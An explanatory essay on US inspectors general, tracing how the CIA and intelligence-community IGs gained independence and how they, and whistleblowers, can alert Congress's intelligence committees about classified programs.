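# Inspectors General as Congress's Informants Inside Classified Agencies

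## What is an inspector general, and why does it report to both its agency and Congress?

An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates a United States government agency from within, under a statute that guarantees some independence from the agency's head. IGs belong to the executive branch, which carries out the laws under the president's leadership, but they also have a legal duty to tell Congress, the elected legislature, about problems inside the agency. Reporting to both the agency and Congress is called dual reporting, and it is unusual for an executive official.

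Congress passes laws and approves money for the departments and agencies under the president. It then has to find out whether they spent the money properly and obeyed the law. Congress does most of this work, called oversight, through committees that each follow certain agencies. A committee can summon officials and demand documents, but its members have to know what to ask for, and an agency's head seldom has much reason to volunteer bad news.

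A Congressional Research Service primer, *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), counts 70 statutory IGs as of July 2026. The Inspector General Act of 1978 governs 63 of them, and the other seven have their own statutes. Five of those seven oversee bodies that belong to Congress, such as the Library of Congress. The other two are the IG of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), who covers programs under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who oversees the 18 US intelligence bodies.

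### Why Congress wanted an insider

The office developed piecemeal. The State Department got an "IG and Comptroller" in 1959, and the Kennedy administration created an IG for the Department of Agriculture in 1962. The model for later offices was the one created in 1976 at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and audit and investigation units too weak to deal with it. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who would answer directly to the secretary and run no programs. IGs under the 1978 Act still may not run programs, because they would end up auditing their own work.

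*Fraud in Government* (1978), the record of a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing held two months after the Act became law, shows how badly the agencies policed themselves. The witness was Comptroller General Elmer Staats, who led Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). His auditors had begun looking at seven agencies in 1976. Until shortly before the hearing, none of the seven had put anyone in charge of seeking out fraud. About 70 percent of their investigative staff had no earlier experience of fraud cases, and about 80 percent had no formal training in them. Staats attributed this to officials' focus on running their programs, such as getting loans out to borrowers, rather than to dishonesty. Employees who did report suspicions lost interest when nothing came of it. Nobody knew how much money was being lost, and a Justice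 Department estimate cited by one senator ranged from $2.5 billion to $25 billion a year.

Staats also said that members of Congress were too busy legislating to examine federal programs methodically. GAO existed to make up for this, but it worked from outside the agencies and had to cover the whole government.

The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act concluded that Congress could not count on the people running a program to expose its faults. The committee wrote in its report that they would "not always identify or come forward with evidence of failings" (quoted in Garvey, 2021, *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*). It wanted an "outsider", meaning someone with no stake in the programs under review. But the IG was also to have an insider's access, with an office in the building and a right to the files. Most of the 1978 Act is meant to combine that independence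 and access in one person.

### What the 1978 Act provides

The Act originally covered twelve agencies. Its text is now in sections 401 to 424 of the U.S. Code title *Government Organization and Employees*. Whoever appoints an IG must choose solely on the basis of integrity and proven ability in a field such as auditing, law or investigations, without regard to political affiliation. The IG reports to, and is under the "general supervision" of, the agency's head, or the deputy if the head delegates the task. Nobody else in the agency may supervise the IG.

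General supervision gives an agency's head little authority over an IG. The head can argue with the IG and comment on what the IG writes. But outside certain national security exceptions, the same section forbids the head and the deputy to prevent the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing any audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena (a legally binding demand for evidence).

IGs also have a right to timely access to all agency records related to the agency's programs. Under the U.S. Code, another law overrides that right only if Congress has expressly named the IG in it and limited the access. IGs can take testimony under oath, hire their own staff and meet directly with the agency's head. If a company or a private person defies an IG's subpoena, a federal court can enforce it.

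An IG may not, however, subpoena a federal agency. When officials in the IG's own agency refuse to hand over a file, the IG reports the refusal to the agency's head and describes it to Congress in the next regular report. This process doesn't involve a judge, so the IG's access to the agency's files ultimately depends on whether anyone in Congress objects to the refusal.

The IG issues regular reports twice a year, at the end of April and the end of October. Each goes first to the agency's head, and the U.S. Code requires the head to send it to the relevant committees within 30 days. The head may attach comments but may not alter the text. Each report covers serious problems, recommendations that the agency has not acted on, and any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG's independence, such as by restricting the IG's budget or delaying access to information.

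The U.S. Code requires IGs to keep the agency's head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about fraud and other serious problems through these reports "and otherwise", which allows for testimony, briefings and letters. June Gibbs Brown, then the IG at the Department of Health and Human Services, told a Senate committee in 1998 that information had to reach Congress "without prior agency and administration clearance", as Garvey recounts. An IG can also report a serious or flagrant problem in a seven-day letter, which the agency's head must pass to Congress within a week.

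The president nominates 35 of the 70 IGs, and the Senate confirms them. They serve in the cabinet departments and larger agencies, and at the CIA and the office of the IC IG. The heads of smaller bodies, such as the Peace Corps, appoint the other 35. Intelligence agencies have both kinds. The president appoints the IG of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, while the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency appoints that agency's IG.

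Whoever appoints an IG can generally also dismiss the IG, with notice to Congress in most cases. An agency-appointed IG's job therefore depends on the person whose agency the IG audits. Gary Kepplinger, a former general counsel of GAO, argued that independence grows with the distance between the appointing authority and the agency. The Congressional Research Service also presents the opposing view that presidential appointment can make the office more political. Confirmation is also slow, and an acting IG, who fills the office temporarily without Senate confirmation for it, may hesitate to offend those who could grant the permanent post.

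### One audit, from opening to report

In 2018 the IG at the Department of Labor audited Job Corps, a federal job-training program for young people. An IG can begin such an audit because a statute requires it, because members of Congress ask for it, or because the IG has seen something worrying. The secretary of labor cannot forbid it.

The auditors work from the department's own records and can subpoena a contractor who withholds documents. They follow the Yellow Book, GAO's government auditing standards. These require a supervisor to track the work and the team to document the evidence for its findings. The auditors of Job Corps concluded that the program could not show it had helped trainees into meaningful jobs related to their training. They attributed this mainly to staff not following certain program policies and to poor services for trainees moving into work.

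When an IG sends final recommendations to the secretary, the IG must also send the document to the committees responsible for the department and post it on the IG's website within three days. The secretary then has six months to decide what to do about each finding, and a year from the date of the report to finish doing it. If the department misses that deadline, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report until the department is done. The IG cannot order the secretary to do anything, and the secretary may reject a recommendation, but Congress will know what the IG recommended.

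Audits are an IG's broadest inquiries. An inspection or evaluation usually covers one facility or one part of a program, and an investigation examines the conduct of particular people. The IG at the Department of Veterans Affairs used all three to examine long waits for medical care: an audit of several facilities in one region, an inspection of a single facility, and an investigation of employees who had allegedly manipulated the waiting times. Only the investigation could lead directly to prosecution or dismissal.

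### What each reader of the reports gains

An IG reports problems directly to the agency's head, bypassing the agency's own hierarchy. In a large department, bad news otherwise reaches the head through the officials it embarrasses. The Justice Department had no statutory IG until 1988, and GAO's *Justice Department* (1986) found that reports there passed through several other officials before reaching the attorney general.

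Through the IG, Congress gains somebody who knows the agency's systems, reads its files all year and must report when officials get in the way. People disagree about how far this makes the IG a servant of Congress. The law journal article *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* puts helping congressional oversight at the core of the office, and objects to IGs who spend their time on law enforcement that the agency or the Justice Department could do. That reading gives one half of the job more weight than the Act does. The Act names the agency head and Congress in the same sentence as the recipients of the IG's information, and makes preventing fraud a purpose in its own right.

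### The Justice Department's objection

In February 1977, while the bill was before the House, the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional. John Harmon, acting head of the office that gives the executive branch its legal opinions, explained why in the Department of Justice's *Inspector General Legislation* (1977). He argued that the Constitution vests executive power in the president, and that this includes control over what the executive branch tells Congress. An IG would be an executive officer supervised by an agency head, but would send Congress reports that no superior had cleared and would have to hand over any document Congress asked for. In his view, the president could then no longer assert executive privilege, the claimed right to keep certain confidential information from Congress. Harmon wrote that the bill made IGs "neither fish nor fowl", with "divided and possibly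 inconsistent obligations" to two branches of government.

He also believed that constant reporting turned oversight into day-to-day supervision of the executive, though he conceded that Congress had already passed numerous laws with similar requirements. He thought it improper to make the president give Congress reasons for removing an IG. He proposed instead that all reports come from the agency's head, who would control their contents.

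Congress conceded little except the route by which IGs' reports would reach it. The bill would have had IGs report directly to Congress, but the Act sends their semiannual reports through the agency head, who can add to them but not edit them. The Act, passed in October 1978, kept the IG under "general supervision" and retained the seven-day rule and the duty to explain a removal. The Senate committee answered the charge of divided loyalty by arguing that a conflict of interest already existed wherever auditors worked for the person whose programs they audited. Harmon's remedy would have left that conflict in place, and committees that heard only from agency heads would still have relied on those officials to report failures in their own programs.

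Harmon was right about the tension, all the same, and judges have not made it go away. The Supreme Court has called the autonomy of IGs "vital" to what Congress intended, according to Garvey, while also treating the agency's head as the IG's supervisor and the IG as part of the agency. (How far Congress may restrict the president's power to remove an IG is a separate constitutional question.)

The Justice Department's *Congressional Requests for Information from Inspectors General Concerning Open Criminal Investigations* (1989) advised that, barring extraordinary circumstances, IGs must decline to give Congress confidential details of open criminal cases. In August 2014, 47 IGs complained to congressional leaders that some agencies were refusing them records (Congressional Research Service, 2016). In July 2015, the department's lawyers issued a memorandum supporting limits on IGs' access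 to certain sensitive material. Light (2015), a scholar of public administration, told senators that the memorandum would cause a "tectonic" shift because an IG would have to wait for the attorney general's permission. Congress strengthened the right of access by statute in 2016, but the attorney general can still keep grand jury material from most IGs.

### Why secrecy raises the stakes

Congress has many other ways to learn about Job Corps. Trainees can write to their representatives, reporters can visit the training centers, a contractor can sue, and anyone can read the audit. Congress loses most of these sources when an agency's work is classified, because only people with a security clearance may know about it.

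The public also can't count on seeing the IG's reports. The statutes for the CIA's IG and the IC IG do not explicitly require them to publish their reports, and the 1978 Act does not authorize any IG to release material that an executive order protects for national security. The Act does not, however, permit anyone to withhold information from Congress. This leaves the IG with very few readers, namely the agency's head and the House and Senate intelligence committees, which oversee US intelligence agencies. If the head does nothing, the committees may be the only others able to act. But they have few ways to check what an IG tells them, so a timid or mistaken IG can mislead them without anyone noticing.

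Congress requires the IC IG to certify in each semiannual report whether he or she has had "full and direct access to all information" relevant to the job. But it has accepted weaker rules where secrets are at stake. Unlike other agencies, intelligence agencies need not have a coordinator who teaches employees their rights when they report wrongdoing. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense, after consulting the DNI, may stop an inquiry by the IG of the NSA or of three other defense intelligence agencies, or deny that IG information, if the secretary judges this necessary to protect vital national security interests. The secretary must then send the armed services and intelligence committees a statement of reasons within seven days, and the IG may send them comments on it.

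## How did US intelligence agencies come to have independent inspectors general?

The CIA had an inspector general for almost 38 years before Congress made the office independent. The modern post dates from January 1952, according to the CIA's own history of the office. The inspector general worked for the agency's director, who chose him, set the size of his staff and received his reports. Congress changed this arrangement only after two scandals, a decade apart. The other intelligence agencies got inspectors general with similar independence later, mostly between 2010 and 2014.

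### The director's own inspector

In June 1973 the CIA's director abolished routine inspections of the agency's offices and cut the inspection staff to five people. The deputy inspector general later explained that the agency's leaders thought inspectors had already found most of the serious problems. The CIA brought the inspections back in 1975 on the advice of the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry into the agency's activities inside the United States. The commission had found that even the CIA's own inspectors could not always see operational details.

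The Senate's Church Committee, set up to investigate abuses by the intelligence agencies, published a much fuller account of the office in 1976. The CIA had refused to let its IG see the files of Operation CHAOS, which spied on American protesters. From the early 1950s, the agency had also given LSD to people without their knowledge. Inspectors missed the project when they surveyed the division responsible in 1957, but they found it in 1963, and the CIA then ended it. The 1957 report did describe some of the division's research on controlling human behavior as "unethical and illicit", but the IG neither told the CIA's general counsel nor asked anyone to stop the work.

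The CIA was also opening private mail in New York, and its IG knew this was illegal. He testified that he had seen no need to tell the director so, because "everybody knew that it was". His inspectors had come across parts of the program while surveying two offices, but nobody had reviewed it as a whole.

Most inspectors were CIA officers who served for two or three years and then returned to other parts of the agency. An unwritten rule kept them from inspecting their own directorate. One former inspector believed that the IG had agreed to break this rule for the counterintelligence staff by sending only people from its directorate to inspect it. One member of the inspection team had been the staff's deputy chief. Another former inspector complained that the IG increasingly tailored recommendations to what he thought management would accept.

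The Church Committee wanted the IG to be available to congressional committees and to report to them in some form. It did not ask for the president to appoint the IG, because it feared this might give the office "a political coloration". People who knew the office had also warned the committee that CIA employees would tell the IG less if people outside the agency read the IG's reports.

The second scandal was the Iran-Contra affair, which became public in 1986. Members of the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund the Contras, a rebel army in Nicaragua. In November 1987, the congressional committees investigating the affair reported that the CIA's IG appeared to have lacked the "manpower, resources or tenacity" to find key facts that other investigators had found. They recommended an independent IG, created by statute and confirmed by the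 Senate. Senator Arlen Specter had introduced a bill to create one the previous month.

### The CIA's case against a statutory inspector general

William Webster, a former judge who had become CIA director in 1987, opposed the bill at a hearing on March 1, 1988, recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *S. 1818-To Establish an Independent Inspector General* (1988). He accepted much of the criticism. His own special counsel had found that the IG had too few investigators for a major case, and that they had no formal training in investigation and kept no verbatim records or signed statements. Webster had since enlarged the staff, raised the IG to the rank of a deputy director and arranged for the IG to report directly to him. Specter pointed out that the CIA had announced the same rank and direct reporting in 1976.

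Webster had several objections to going further. He thought subpoenas would discourage people from cooperating voluntarily, and that enforcing one in court could expose a secret relationship with a contractor. His prepared statement, in the CIA's *Briefing Book for the DDCI* (1988), adds that compelled evidence might spoil a later prosecution. Congress had also deliberately denied the CIA subpoena and police powers in 1947. He said foreign informants and allied intelligence services might hold back information if an official independent of the director could read it. He also wanted to choose his own IG, because he doubted a political appointment process would give him the professional he needed.

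Webster's most basic objection was to dual reporting. "Does he work for me or does he work for you?" he asked Specter. The Justice Department had made much the same complaint about the 1978 Act. Webster considered it his own duty to report wrongdoing to Congress and told the senators to hold him accountable for it.

The IGs of two other departments that handled secrets gave evidence for the other side. June Gibbs Brown, then at the Defense Department, had authority over the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency and said that her work there had caused no security problems. Sherman Funk said the same of intelligence work at the State Department. Webster replied that, as he understood it, these IGs looked for fraud and waste and saw little of the most sensitive material. If he was right, their clean record was weaker evidence, because they had had few chances to endanger the most sensitive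 secrets. But he admitted that he was relying on what others had told him. Brown also said that every agency had testified against having an IG before it got one, though Funk knew of one exception, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Specter's best argument was about Webster's successors. He asked what would happen if the next director resembled Webster's predecessor, William Casey, who had run the CIA during Iran-Contra and withheld information from the committee. Webster answered that only a "very, very errant" director would fail to realize that Congress would ultimately find out. Specter replied that "ultimately" could be a long time, and that Congress had taken 14 months to learn of the arms sales to Iran. Charles Bowsher, who had succeeded Staats as head of GAO, admired Webster's reforms but asked the senators whether those reforms would still be in place in ten years.

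The committee gave Webster a chance to prove himself. In the meantime Congress required the CIA's director to tell the intelligence committees whenever he chose or removed an IG, and to send them a summary of the IG's work every six months. Even this modest step nearly led to a veto. A CIA memorandum of June 1988 records that the Justice Department thought parts of it unconstitutional and that CIA officials had tried to talk the administration out of vetoing the bill. Britt Snider, a lawyer on the committee's staff, warned the agency that without the provision Senator John Glenn would try to put the CIA under the 1978 Act.

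By October 1989 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had read two of the summaries and a number of the IG's reports. It called the work "uneven" in *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991 for Intelligence Activities* (1989). The committee said the IG still belonged to the management team, served at the director's discretion, and relied too heavily on inspectors who would soon need jobs elsewhere in the agency. It did not blame the staff's competence. On November 7, opponents tried to strip the new IG from the bill on the Senate floor and lost by 64 votes to 34 (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 289*). President George H. W. Bush signed the law over the CIA's objection.

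### What the 1989 law gave, and what it left out

Under the new law, the president appoints the CIA's IG with Senate confirmation. Only the president can remove the IG, and he must give the intelligence committees his reasons in writing. The law also gave the office its own budget account and a permanent staff. The CIA had treated its IG's reports as internal papers, but now the chairman or the senior minority member of either committee could demand any of them.

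The law also required the IG to report directly to the committees in three situations: when the IG and the director could not settle a dispute about the IG's duties, when an inquiry focused on the director or acting director, and when the IG could not get important documents (Kaiser 1989, *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*). The 1978 Act had no equivalent, so in this respect the CIA's IG had a better channel to Congress than the IGs of ordinary departments.

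In other respects the office was weaker. The CIA had failed to prevent a statutory IG, but it had won much of the argument over the IG's powers. The law omitted the subpoena power in Specter's bill. It also required the IG to send evidence of crimes to the attorney general through the director, while other IGs sent it directly. Specter's bill had copied the 1978 Act's duty to keep Congress informed by reports "and otherwise". Webster had objected to "and otherwise" at the hearing because he could not tell what it meant apart from being "on call" to Congress. Kaiser found no general duty to keep Congress informed in the law.

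GAO had advised Congress to add the CIA to the 1978 Act so that all IGs would work under one set of rules. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence preferred to amend the CIA's own statute because it did not want the IG's powers to conflict with the director's duty to protect intelligence sources. It also insisted that the IG have experience in foreign intelligence. Funk had supported this at the hearing ("You have to know what to ask"), whereas Bowsher thought such experience helpful but not essential. The requirement fits poorly with the 1978 Act's idea of the IG as an outsider, since it limits the choice to people who have worked in the field they will inspect.

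The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a hearing on Frederick Hitz's nomination to the new post in September 1990, published as *Nomination of Frederick P. Hitz to Be Inspector General* (1990). Opinions differ on how much the change achieved. Afsheen John Radsan, a law professor and former CIA lawyer, and his co-author called the results "mixed" at best. They thought the statutory IG had exposed no major failing that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but had in some cases shown an independence that might have been impossible without the law.

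### One inspector general for programs that cross agencies

Until 2004 the CIA's director also coordinated the other intelligence agencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave that job to a new official, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act allowed but did not require the DNI to create an inspector general (IG), and it let the DNI decide which of the powers in the 1978 Act the IG would have.

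The DNI did set up the office, but its authority covered only the DNI's own staff. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) explains that each agency's IG could examine that agency, but no IG had authority over matters involving several agencies. The Church Committee had criticized the same weakness inside the CIA, where inspectors saw the mail-opening program only in pieces.

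In October 2010 Congress replaced this optional IG with the IC IG through the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010 (now 50 U.S.C. § 3033). The president appoints the IC IG with the Senate's consent, on much the same nonpartisan terms as other IGs. The IC IG reports to the DNI and may audit, inspect or investigate any program within the DNI's responsibility and authority, in any agency. The office can issue subpoenas but rarely seems to need them. It issued none between October 2025 and March 2026, although it helped prosecutors and other agencies obtain eight grand jury subpoenas.

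The 2010 act also put the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites, and two other defense intelligence agencies under the 1978 Act, but the heads of those agencies still appointed their IGs. That arrangement looked weak after June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden began to reveal the scale of the NSA's surveillance. *NSA needs independent inspector general* (Snider and Battaglia, 2013) argued for more independence. Snider, the lawyer who had dealt with the CIA in 1988, had since served as its IG, and Charles Battaglia was another veteran of the committee's staff. They conceded that an independent IG would not catch every violation, but thought that one would be more likely to catch them and would increase public support for the agency. In 2014 Congress made the IGs of the NSA and the NRO presidential appointees, subject to Senate confirmation.

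### The size of the job, and the powers the IC IG lacks

Twelve IGs now oversee the 18 intelligence bodies between them. The IC IG's own mandate extends across about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel and roughly $100 billion in programs. The size of the IC IG's staff is classified. In the six months to March 2026 the office issued five reports from audits and inspections, with 30 recommendations, and completed 11 investigations, two of which upheld the allegations. Its hotline received 1,177 contacts, and 318 of them became complaints. (A few employees' complaints go on to Congress under a separate procedure.)

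Much of this work is similar to that of any other IG. Investigators confirmed, for example, that a contractor had helped others obtain project management certificates fraudulently. After a hotline tip, inspectors examined the office that would keep the DNI's staff running in an emergency, and managers fixed some of the problems before the State of the Union address in February 2026. Congress has also assigned the IC IG a review of how the FBI handles its confidential informants, which an IG with authority over only the DNI's own staff could not have done.

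The IC IG's office used the same report to ask Congress for more power. Its investigators must investigate violations of law, but they have no explicit authority to carry out search warrants, make arrests or carry firearms. When they find evidence of a crime, they report it to the attorney general and depend on other agencies to pursue it. The office wants to employ criminal investigators with access to law enforcement databases, and notes that comparable IGs already have such investigators.

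It also has little authority over the other IGs. The IC IG chairs a forum where all 12 meet to share information and sort out who should handle a case, but the chair cannot give the others orders. Since 2019 the law has required a system to notify the IC IG of whistleblower complaints made to the other IGs about the DNI's programs. In practice the IC IG gets reports compiled by hand from the few offices that take part, too late to be much use. (The office also has trouble getting records from the agencies themselves.)

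The IC IG has therefore asked for power to set binding procedures and deadlines for sharing reports, and to name a lead office when several IGs have a claim to the same case. The Pentagon's IG has similar powers over IGs within that department. The IC IG's office says each IG would stay independent, though the change would also give one presidential appointee more influence over the other 11. Currently, if the IGs cannot agree on who should investigate, they must refer the question to the DNI and the head of the agency concerned, so the officials in charge of a program may choose who inspects it.

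## How does an inspector general warn Congress about a secret program?

The IC IG has only a few ways to alert Congress, and most go through the DNI. The U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* requires the IC IG to keep the DNI "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. The IC IG must keep the intelligence committees "similarly informed", but "in the manner prescribed by this section". This duty is narrower than the 1978 Act's duty to inform Congress through regular reports "and otherwise".

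The semiannual report is too slow for an emergency. The statute provides three faster channels: the seven-day letter, direct notice to the committees in certain situations, and a procedure for employees who want to take an "urgent concern" to Congress.

### The letter that inspectors general rarely send

An IG who learns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, abuse or deficiency must report it immediately to the agency's head. The head then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress, and may add comments but not alter the text. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law explicitly gives this duty to 68 of the 70 statutory IGs, all except those of the Capitol Police and GAO. When the report comes from the Intelligence Community IG, the Director of National Intelligence sends it to the intelligence committees. Any part about a particular department also goes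 to the committees that oversee it.

A hostile agency head can spend the week preparing a rebuttal but cannot lawfully hold the letter longer than that. The IG has much more room for delay, because the IG decides whether a problem is serious enough to need a letter, and IGs have rarely decided that one is. *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress* (Federal News Network, 2012) reports GAO's finding that only one IG sent a seven-day letter in the three years from fiscal 2008, and that none did between 1990 and the middle of 1998.

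The missing letters became a political issue in 2012. The IG of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, had spent nearly a year investigating a Las Vegas conference that cost about $800,000. The agency's leaders knew about the investigation, but Congress learned of it only when it became public that April. In August, Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, wrote to 73 IGs to ask whether they had sent any seven-day letters since January 2009 and whether they had conducted other investigations without telling Congress, Government Executive (2012) reported. The Department of Transportation's IG had sent no such letters, according to DOT-OIG's *Letter to Chairman Issa Regarding Use of the Seven-Day Letter* (2012).

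GAO explained that IGs and agencies often resolve problems informally. Issa similarly said that IGs kept the letter as a last resort, "to leverage agency leadership into taking action". If that is right, the threat of a letter may be enough to get a problem fixed, and the low numbers don't prove that IGs are timid. But an agency head who gives in to avoid a letter also avoids telling Congress. The press eventually learned of the Las Vegas story, but it would have a much harder time learning about a classified program. Outsiders also can't easily tell how often IGs send letters about such programs, since the letters would normally be classified.

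### When the inspector general must go straight to the committees

In five situations the IC IG bypasses the DNI. The IC IG must then notify the intelligence committees immediately and send them a report:

- The IC IG and the DNI cannot settle a disagreement that affects the IC IG's work.
- An inquiry focuses on a current or former senior intelligence official. This covers the heads of the intelligence agencies and anyone in a post that the president or the DNI fills, even temporarily.
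- The IC IG has to report possible criminal conduct by one of these officials to the Justice Department.
- The Justice Department tells the IC IG whether it will prosecute such an official.
- The IC IG has exhausted every alternative and still cannot get important documents.

The 1989 law gave the CIA's IG only three such triggers. In most of these situations the DNI would be a poor choice to relay the report, because the DNI is a party to the dispute, the subject of the inquiry, or perhaps the person who appointed the subject. The DNI gets no chance to comment first.

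Officials can still slow the process, particularly when it concerns documents. As long as an agency keeps promising to produce a file, the IC IG may find it hard to say that every alternative has failed. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reported "substantive delays" in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. It has no technical access of its own to most records outside the DNI's office, so its staff must often request them through units led by, or closely tied to, the people under investigation.

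The DNI can also forbid the IC IG to begin or finish an inquiry, much as the secretary of defense can with the NSA's IG. The DNI must likewise send the committees the reasons within seven days, so even a DNI who uses this power to hide something has to tell Congress about the blocked inquiry.

### The dispute over classified information

These channels depend on what the IG has found, and an agency's employees may know of wrongdoing that its IG has missed. Since 1912 a statute has protected the right of federal employees to give information to Congress. The executive branch maintained that the statute did not entitle them to hand over classified information without permission.

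Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, made the question urgent in 1995 when he told Representative Robert Torricelli about a Guatemalan colonel who had been a paid CIA informant. The colonel was a suspect in the killings of an American innkeeper and of a guerrilla leader married to an American lawyer. Torricelli, a member of the House intelligence committee, made the story public, and the CIA's director later took away Nuccio's access to the agency's secrets.

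In November 1996 the Justice Department advised the CIA that the president controls access to national security information. In the department's view, Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to disclose such information to its members without authorization. The Senate disagreed, and in 1998 it passed a bill to inform employees that they could give Congress classified evidence of wrongdoing without asking first. The Clinton administration considered the bill unconstitutional.

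Both sides also had practical arguments. An employee who sees only part of an operation may misunderstand it, or expose an informant by describing it to the wrong person. But officials who have broken the law are unlikely to give a subordinate permission to report them.

The House proposed sending complaints through the IGs, and its approach became the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of October 1998. Under the act, the agency's head sees a complaint before Congress does but has no right to veto it. The constitutional argument continued, with Congress stating in the act that it saw no legal basis for requiring permission and President Clinton saying when he signed it that he could still control the disclosure of classified information to Congress.

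Despite its name, the act mainly created a way to report. Most of the protection against reprisals came later, from other laws and a presidential directive. Under a newer provision in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), people who report secrets they were not supposed to know do not violate their nondisclosure agreements if they follow the security rules when making the disclosure.

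### What makes a concern urgent, and who decides

An urgent concern can take three forms. The first is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must involve national security and be more than a policy disagreement. The second is making a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning such an activity, or deliberately withholding such a fact from Congress. The third is reprisal against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

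For complaints to the IC IG, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The employee submits a written complaint, or describes it aloud for the IC IG's staff to write down, and confirms an intention to report it to Congress.
2. Within 14 calendar days of that confirmation, the IC IG decides whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the IC IG sends it to the DNI.
3. Within seven calendar days of receiving it, the DNI forwards it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.

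A credible complaint should therefore reach the committees within three weeks of the employee's confirmation. The IC IG must tell the employee about each step within three days of taking it. Employees of the NSA and other intelligence agencies can go to their own IGs instead. Those IGs' designated deputies have seven days under the U.S. Code to pass on any complaint they receive.

Under an earlier version of the statute, the 14 days ran from the day the complaint arrived. The new wording suits people who want an investigation but haven't decided whether to involve Congress. But a complaint can also remain pending indefinitely if the employee doesn't know to confirm, or if nobody at the office asks.

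Until 2022, the law did not specify who in the executive branch made the final decision on whether a complaint was urgent. This mattered in 2019, when the DNI held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the IC IG had judged urgent and credible. In March 2022 Congress gave the IC IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. In December 2022 it widened the definition of an urgent concern, which had covered only activities that were within the DNI's responsibility and involved classified information.

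The IC IG's sole authority protects a complaint from the DNI, but it also makes the IC IG's refusal final. The statute lets an employee approach Congress if the IC IG "does not find credible" the complaint, although it does not mention complaints that the IC IG finds credible but not urgent. A flowchart published by the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community shows the procedure ending when the IC IG decides that a complaint does not meet the definition of an urgent concern. On that reading, the procedure gives an employee no route to the committees if the IC IG considers the complaint not urgent. The employee cannot ask a judge to decide either, because the statute bars judicial review of any action that the IC IG or the DNI takes under it.

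### The employee's own route, and the missing deadline

An employee can contact either or both committees directly if the IC IG does not find the complaint credible or passes it on inaccurately. The employee must first send the DNI, through the IC IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then get and follow the DNI's directions on how to contact the committees securely.

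The DNI's directions serve a reasonable purpose, since a complaint may include informants' names or details of a collection method, and somebody has to arrange a safe room, a courier or a suitable reader. But the DNI has no deadline for giving them, so a DNI who dislikes a complaint can simply not reply instead of rejecting it.

An employee who filed a complaint in 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, had waited nearly eight months for directions by February 2026, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). The group, which represents the employee, conceded that the DNI's general counsel "might be technically correct" that the law sets no timeline, but argued that no reasonable person would read the law as allowing an unlimited wait. The law bars courts from reviewing "an action taken" by the DNI, so a lawyer could argue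 that a court may still review a failure to act.

While waiting, the employee may tell the committees' members or staff that a complaint exists and when it went to the IC IG. The committees can then press the DNI for the rest, though they won't know from this notice what the complaint is about.

Section 306 of the U.S. Senate's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, introduced in 2026, would let employees go to the committees without directions if the DNI had not provided any within seven calendar days of receiving the employee's statement. It would set the same limit for the CIA's director. The summary in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) instead says the section would require the IGs to provide the guidance within seven days. The bill's own wording would work better for the employee,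 who wouldn't have to depend on an IG getting an answer from the DNI.

The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, but as of August the full Senate had not yet acted on it. The House intelligence committee has approved its own version (ExecutiveGov, 2026), and the two chambers would have to agree on one text before the deadline could become law.

Senator Ron Wyden voted against the bill but welcomed section 306. He objected that it did not help employees who fear retaliation and do not want the DNI or the CIA's director to see the details of their complaints at all. Under the present procedure, the DNI receives the complaint before Congress does, whether or not the IC IG believes it. The IC IG generally may not reveal who complained without that person's consent, but in a program that only a few people know about, the details could be enough to identify them.

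Wyden also proposed an amendment to restore whistleblower protections that the committee had included in its earlier bills, in some cases for five years. It failed 8 to 9, with every Republican on the committee voting against it and everyone else voting in favor.

Employees who suffer reprisals can complain to their own agency and then ask the IC IG to convene an outside panel to review the result. At the end of March 2026, the IC IG was still considering 28 such requests. In the preceding six months, the office had also closed the cases of two CIA employees who alleged reprisals, partly for disclosures they had made through the urgent-concern procedure, and had substantiated neither allegation.

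### Seven complaints, none forwarded

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the IC IG received seven urgent-concern complaints and sent none of them to the DNI or Congress, according to the office's semiannual report. The office decided that three were not urgent concerns and that the people who filed two others had no right to use the procedure. One employee withdrew the plan to tell Congress, which ended the procedure, although the office is still reviewing the allegations. The seventh complaint was still open.

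One of the three complaints rejected as not urgent alleged that an equal employment office had mishandled a discrimination complaint and disclosed protected information. The IC IG treated this as a personal employment grievance, which seems a fair reading of the definition.

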